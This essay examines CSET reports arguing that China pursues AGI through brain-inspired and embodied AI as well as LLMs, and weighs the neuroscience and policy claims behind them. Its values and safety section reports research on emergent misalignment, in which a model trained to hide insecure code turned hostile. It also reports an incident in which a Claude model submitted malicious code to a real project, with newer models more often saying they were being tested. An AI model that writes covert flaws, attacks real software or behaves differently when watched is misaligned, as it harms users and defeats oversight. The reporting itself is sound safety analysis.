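The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* also questions how much a complete map of the brain would teach us, since knowing every connection and weight in ChatGPT has not led to a deep understanding of how it works. This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to extract principles from a connectome. It matters less for someone who only wants a working copy, although the 2020 CSET report noted that wiring alone would not be enough to make one.

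Riesenhuber does not appear to have endorsed this route, and his own research does not need a complete map.

### Designing the parts

A cognitive architecture is a system built from separate parts, for functions such as memory, reasoning and goals, that work together in fixed ways. Some evidence from the brain supports this design. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, writes in the workshop report that the brain's language network is separate from its systems for knowledge and reasoning. Ali Minai of the University of Cincinnati adds that animals start life with an architecture shaped by evolution, whereas an LLM starts as a generic network and must learn nearly everything, which is one reason it needs so much data.

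Zhu Songchun, whose rejection of scaling features in the 2025 CSET report, is a prominent advocate of designed systems. According to a profile reposted on futurology.today, he wants "small data, big task" AI that can reason towards a goal from very little input, and he accuses LLM developers of doing the reverse. His institute has proposed the Tong Test, which would place an AI in a simulated world and give it an open-ended series of physical and social tasks. The test would usefully complement written exams. But the institute designed it around its own idea of intelligence, so success would be more convincing if outside groups ran the test and also entered LLM-based agents.

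The argument from separate brain areas is also somewhat weaker now. Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks who helped organise the workshop, cited Fedorenko's findings and described LLMs as having exceptional language but "rudimentary reasoning abilities". The claim about reasoning is hard to defend after the mathematical proofs of late 2026.

Riesenhuber does not appear to have endorsed Zhu's system, and his own experiments use learned networks without a designed reasoning module.

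### Joining brains to machines

*Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes brain-computer interfaces as a possible route to "hybrid intelligence", in which a person supplies the intentions and a computer adds to what that person can do. Such a system could be very capable without containing an AGI that acts on its own.

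The 2024 report includes an assessment under Riesenhuber's own name, which makes his views easier to separate from his colleagues'. He distinguishes devices that record from the scalp, usually by EEG, from implants. Conventional EEG interfaces could extract only a few bits per minute, or perhaps tens of bits, and newer machine-learning methods have raised this by a factor of ten or more. He considers this enough to monitor attention, fatigue or mood. But he calls controlling drones by EEG a gimmick "at this point", because manual control works much better. Implants can extract vastly more information and can stimulate chosen neurons, but they require surgery. Riesenhuber thought it "highly likely" that minimally invasive devices with high data rates would arrive soon.

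The assessment fits his interest in "augmented cognition" and does not mention AGI.

It is unclear how much a faster connection would add to what people can do. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that people act at about 10 bits per second in activities as different as talking and playing video games. An implant could get around this limit if muscles cause it, but not if the cause is how quickly people think and decide. Even then, the computer could take over some of the thinking.

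### What neuroscientists disagree about

The transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, is the hardest case for advocates of brain-inspired AI. Before 2017, many researchers expected recurrent networks to solve language. These networks feed their activity back into themselves, roughly as brain circuits do, and so carry a memory of what came before. But during training, error signals must pass back through every step of a long text, and they tend to shrink toward zero or grow out of control along the way.

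Transformers avoid this by dropping the feedback. They label each token with its position and compare tokens across the text directly. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that transformers have no internal sense of time, and that their "attention" mechanism has little to do with attention in the brain and would be awkward to build from neurons. AI made its largest recent advance by moving away from the brain, and the essay predicts that AI and neuroscience will continue to diverge.

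Some brain-inspired engineers agree. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who designs brain-like sensors and hardware, told the workshop that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while conventional digital chips kept improving. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, makes nearly the reverse argument, that transformers are the best available model of higher mental functions such as language and reasoning. Fedorenko's group has found similarities between the internal activity of language models and brain activity during language processing. But if transformers resemble brains in important ways, engineers produced that resemblance mostly without trying to copy the brain.

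Advocates of NeuroAI expect gains in energy use, embodiment and learning, but the evidence is uneven. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the thousands that AI chips need. Olin-Ammentorp objects that this ignores how much work each system does. A person speaks 100 to 300 words a minute, roughly 200 to 600 tokens, so a 20-watt brain uses about 2 to 6 joules per token. He finds that LLMs on ordinary chips can match or beat that. His comparison includes models that score only as well as GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, so it is weak evidence about the energy cost of expert-level work. A separate estimate still puts the brain's energy use per connection used below that of most AI hardware. But the claim that brains are far more efficient no longer holds for producing text.

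Spiking networks are one attempt to save energy. Their units send brief pulses only when their input passes a threshold, so inactive units can use very little. Dou (2025), in *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*, reports that a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used this approach in SpikingBrain, which could reason with less energy than mainstream models. SpikingBrain is a large language model, so here brain-inspired AI is a way to build LLMs, not an alternative to them. It appeared eight months after the 2025 CSET report, and Riesenhuber does not seem to have commented on it.

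The case for embodiment depends on what counts as AGI. Fellous and colleagues accept that LLMs may already show "simulated" general intelligence but reserve the "actual" kind for systems with bodies. Christopher Kanan of the University of Rochester would drop the term AGI because it covers both systems that can do most economically valuable work and systems that learn and adapt as people do. He expects LLMs to change what people can do, but not to become human-like. The distinction is sensible, and it weakens the claim that AGI needs a body, because a system that did nearly everything people can do would meet the CSET definition even if its intelligence were "simulated". Bodies, real or simulated, may still be the best way to teach machines physical skills.

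Learning is the most promising of the three. Olin-Ammentorp notes that people can change their behaviour after a single experience and consolidate the change during sleep, while retraining an LLM is expensive and can make it lose some of its general knowledge. Learning is also the problem Riesenhuber has worked on most directly, so his research supports this part of the case much better than the broader claim about AGI.

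Advocates of brain-inspired AI have few recent successes to show. Participants in the August 2025 workshop listed "not enough 'success stories'", or at least not enough visible ones, among their field's weaknesses. They also complained that academic laboratories cannot match the resources of AI companies, so the shortage may partly reflect how little anyone has spent on the alternatives.

David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, signed the 2022 call for investment in NeuroAI. Introducing an interview with him, The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. That order would be good for science but a problem for the idea that the brain is a path to AGI. If LLM-based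 systems keep improving as they have since 2024, insights that take twenty years to arrive might come after AI is already general, though they could still make it cheaper or better at learning.

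## How the view shapes the CSET reports on China

The CSET authors rely heavily on the example of China as well as on the science. They argue that this capable rival is pursuing several routes to AGI at once, while American companies concentrate on LLMs. Most of their evidence comes from the 2023 and 2025 reports that Riesenhuber signed.

### How they chose the papers

For CSET's 2023 report, the authors searched for papers by China-affiliated scientists, published mostly between 2018 and 2022, on twelve topics. The topics included memory, reasoning, self-awareness, emotion, robotics, learning from few examples and brain-like chips. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, was also a topic, but the authors note that it was "not a specific focus".

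Their view of intelligence shaped which research they treated as a precursor to AGI. They picked abilities that AI lacked and that brain-inspired methods or better learning algorithms might supply. Someone who expected AGI to come from LLMs would have made a different list, with more about training data and computing power.

The first searches found about 500 papers. To pick out the most interesting, the authors gave a paper two points if a subject matter expert judged it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. They kept papers with at least three points. They then looked for more work by the people who wrote those papers, searched conferences and institute websites, and ended up with 850 papers.

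The unnamed expert may have been Riesenhuber, but this is only an inference. If so, he approved the conclusions and his judgement also directly shaped the evidence. However, the 2023 report mentions "experts" in the plural in one place.

The 850 papers covered all twelve topics and had more than 2,000 authors. Riesenhuber and his colleagues concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. This seems right, but China publishes so much AI research that finding papers on every topic is unsurprising. They did not compare China with other countries, and they set aside thousands of papers on routine applications, so their collection cannot show how much of Chinese AI research aims at AGI. They also concede that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection, although outsiders can inspect the papers themselves.

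They found the work concentrated in Beijing, where five institutions accounted for 587 papers, or "70 percent" of the total. That share is probably too high, because 587 is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals. A paper with authors at both Peking University and Tsinghua University would count twice.

For the 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues looked for Chinese papers that mentioned both LLMs and AGI. They found 35 in CSET's database and 43 on the web. Hannas, as lead analyst, rejected 15 of these 78 as off topic. The expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on LLM problems that stand in the way of AGI.

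The 24 papers were chosen because they tackle the problems of LLMs, so they can't be used to measure how common doubts about LLMs are. Several are ordinary attempts to improve LLMs, through more efficient fine-tuning or better prompts, rather than arguments against them. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin co-wrote one of the papers, on controlling what a language model writes. Tang founded the LLM company Zhipu, and Yang later founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

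### What the scientists want

The 2025 report's other evidence consists of speeches, interviews and articles by senior Chinese scientists.

| Scientist | Position | View |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Professor at Tsinghua University, founder of Zhipu | Scaling "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee AGI. Models need bodies, and the brain may offer ideas. |
| Huang Tiejun | Founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Scaling will keep working, but AGI needs LLMs, brain-inspired AI and embodiment together. |
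| Xu Bo and Pu Muming | Directors of Chinese Academy of Sciences centres for automation and brain science | Bodies and contact with the environment would help LLMs grow towards AGI. |
| Zeng Yi | Director of a brain-inspired AI laboratory in Xu's institute | AI can be truly meaningful and beneficial "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain" and its evolution. |

Zeng and Zhu Songchun want a foundation other than LLMs, while Tang, Huang, Xu and Pu mainly want to add to LLMs. Xu and Pu also suggest that learning rules from biology could improve or replace backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections, but engineers could change how they train a network without giving up LLMs. Hannas and colleagues are careful to write that these scientists doubt whether LLMs can reach AGI "by themselves", a view that many people at American AI companies could also accept.

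Zhu and Zeng have their own interests, since they run laboratories that depend on support for alternatives to LLMs, just as American companies depend on investors' faith in LLMs. The report mentions only the companies' interest.

Hannas told Kuo, in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, that 84% of the Chinese AI scientists who responded to a survey thought brain-inspired AI was more likely to succeed. This was probably the survey CSET ran in early 2020, before GPT-3 came out, so many of the scientists may have changed their minds since.

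### What China builds and what it funds

China's strongest AI systems of 2026 are LLMs. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among models with public weights on an independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed it rivals the best American models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). China has associated neuroscience with AI since 2014, but no brain-inspired system has come close to these models. One still might, since LLMs also took years to become useful, but the record gives little reason to expect it.

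The Chinese state does support routes to AGI other than LLMs. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which calls on planners to encourage embodied AI, among other technologies, and to "explore pathways" to AGI. The same passage also promotes general-purpose large models. Beijing's city government also supported both in its AGI plan of May 2023. Four of the five items in the relevant part concerned LLMs, and the fifth covered new paths such as embodied and brain-inspired AI.

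Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how it divides its AGI spending between LLMs and alternatives. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that perhaps 30% to 40% goes to alternatives. He based this on the number of funding items in government documents, so one large LLM project could outweigh many small projects on alternatives. Even by his estimate, most state spending on AGI goes to LLMs, and the estimate excludes spending by private companies.

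Much of the support for alternatives may have little to do with AGI. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report for the German research institute MERICS, lists economic growth and military power among the perceived benefits of AI in robots and puts AGI last, as a "possibly". Carnegie Endowment's *Embodied AI* (2025) similarly says robots could "in theory" bring China a lead in AGI. Tobin and Wu (2025) wrote in *Beijing warns robot makers about moving too fast* that the robots that funding had produced by December 2025 "can't really do much yet".

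### Diversification as insurance

Hannas and colleagues call the American focus on LLMs a "monoculture", a farming term for growing a single crop, which lets one disease ruin a whole region's harvest. They argue that if LLMs stall, American companies and universities may have no other method ready, so public money should support several.

This can be good advice even if LLMs are the likelier route, just as it can make sense to insure a house that probably won't burn down. Suppose LLMs have a 20% chance of stalling, and public funding would raise the chance of having another method ready in that case by 10 percentage points. The funding would then have a 2% chance of making the difference, so it would be worthwhile if success were worth more than 50 times its cost, which is a low threshold for something as important as AGI.

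This threshold is so low, however, that the same calculation would justify funding almost any idea with a slight chance of success, so it does not favour the brain over, for example, new kinds of symbolic AI. Both numbers are also disputable. The progress of 2025 and 2026 should lower estimates of the chance that LLMs will stall, and brain-inspired AI has had few successes, so a 10-point gain looks optimistic.

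Hannas and colleagues give no budget, but they cite an estimate that investors put more than $36 billion of venture capital into generative AI in 2023. One per cent of $36 billion is $360 million, which is a lot for academic laboratories but little for the industry. Researchers may be harder to spare than money, since someone who spends ten years on spiking networks cannot spend those years making LLMs safer. Neuroscience also has medical uses whether or not it helps AI, which offsets part of the cost of funding it as insurance.

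China also has a reason to diversify that the United States mostly lacks. Qian points out that Chinese companies are short of computing power, which gives them an incentive to favour theories of AGI in which computing power is not decisive. The same mix of research may not suit a country with plenty of advanced chips. American research is also less uniform than "monoculture" implies. Qian notes that Google DeepMind and World Labs are building world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions.

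The report's comparison with solar panels does not support its case, because the panels already worked when China's government decided early in the century to lead the world in solar power. The challenge was to make them better and cheaper, and China now makes at least 75% of the world's panels. Hannas and colleagues think a strategic investment in alternatives to LLMs "may repeat this success", but no one has a brain-inspired AGI to improve and mass-produce. If anything, the solar story resembles the scaling of LLMs, where companies spent heavily to expand a method that already worked.

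### Watching China and limiting AGI

Both reports also recommend that the United States follow Chinese science more closely through public sources. CSET's 2023 report relied heavily on manual searches, which it says could not go on at scale, and it calls for a permanent professional staff to do the work. This is the reports' most robust recommendation, because better information would be useful whichever route leads to AGI.

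What the analysts look for matters, however. Qian gives the example of MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers regard as purely commercial. In February 2026, MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Many American researchers would see this as a step towards AI that improves itself, but MiniMax did not describe it that way. An analyst who searched for papers and speeches about AGI, as Hannas and colleagues did, could easily miss the claim.

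The 2023 report also encourages contact with Chinese scientists, including on AI safety, and warns both countries against too much secrecy. It cites the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, and cautions that closing off scientific journals could lead to similar mistakes.

Finally, they warn American policymakers against limits on AGI and ethical rules that only one country follows, and against agreements that nobody can verify. They accept that an unrestrained race would be risky too. The strength of this warning depends on how close China is to AGI, which their study was not designed to measure. A pause would be less risky if the nearest rival were years behind. The warning also does not rule out limits that both countries could verify.

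### Values and safety

Hannas and colleagues argue that LLMs are hard to make safe because they have no explicit "moral engine". Developers correct a model's bad answers with human feedback and hope that the corrections carry over to new situations. Hannas and colleagues say they often don't, citing a study in which the same LLM judged the same ethical dilemma differently in different languages. They conclude that "good" and "bad" are just words for an LLM to predict.

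Zhu proposes building values into an AI from the start. These values would give it reasons to explore and set its own tasks, while keeping its behaviour within bounds. His institute's Tong Test accordingly scores an AI on five kinds of value, from elementary self-value to group value.

The argument has the same weakness as the one about reasoning. An LLM might act on values without having a separate part for them. Inconsistency between languages does not rule this out, because people are inconsistent too. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language.

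Zhu's design would also face the problem of new situations. Someone has to put the values into a form a machine can use, and the machine still has to apply them to cases its designers never considered.

Hannas and colleagues write that an AGI driven by the Communist Party's values would reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". A method that fixed an AGI's values perfectly would make this danger worse, because it would solve the technical problem of control but not the political problem of who chooses the values.

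In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. So the model had apparently linked one kind of bad conduct to many others, which is hard to explain if "good" and "bad" are only words to it. But the result also suggests that a little bad training can undo a lot of good training.

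*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

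Hannas and colleagues are therefore right that training values into LLMs is unreliable, but they have not shown that an explicit moral engine would work better. Zhu's approach does not appear to have faced comparable tests.

### The later reports and their critics

Riesenhuber's colleagues continued the argument in two reports that he read in draft but did not co-author. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) describe what they regard as a trial of Zhu's ideas. Zhu is chief scientist of an institute in Wuhan that has developed a "social simulator", a virtual society whose inhabitants interact as people would. Its developers want to use it to predict the effects of policies and to monitor the movement of people in large cities. Hannas and colleagues fear a system that governs people and becomes more intelligent by doing so. Their worry is reasonable as far as surveillance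 is concerned, but they rely largely on what the developers and Chinese officials say about the project. A simulator could also be very useful to a government without bringing AGI any closer.

The second report, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025), includes a comment from Riesenhuber. He says that in LLMs words "are not grounded in experiences of the real world", so the model has to infer what they mean from their relations to one another. He thinks this makes misinterpretation and hallucination more likely. The comment is his clearest criticism of LLMs outside the joint reports, although he does not mention AGI in it.

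Pu Muming, whom the same report quotes, agrees that an LLM needs a physical system to interact with the world, but he concludes that it "can serve as the brain of the robot". If LLMs mainly lack experience, giving them cameras and limbs may be easier than starting over with another kind of AI. Hannas and colleagues also acknowledge that embodiment will not automatically produce AGI, and that much of the Chinese research may lead only to better robots.

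No one seems to have published a detailed critique of these reports, but other writers dispute the idea of a race to AGI that runs through them. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls that idea misleading and argues that American companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names CSET among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on the subject.

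The Jamestown Foundation (2025) is closer to CSET and considers AGI a top priority for the Communist Party. In an August 2025 article for CSET, Hannas and Chang argue that China is pursuing both AGI and everyday uses of AI, and sees no conflict between them. Qian's position is in between, and she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She notes that the new Five-Year Plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and that scientists who want AGI often present their work as serving the government's economic goals. If she is right, some of the official support that CSET documents may be for robots and economic growth, even where the scientists who receive it hope for AGI.
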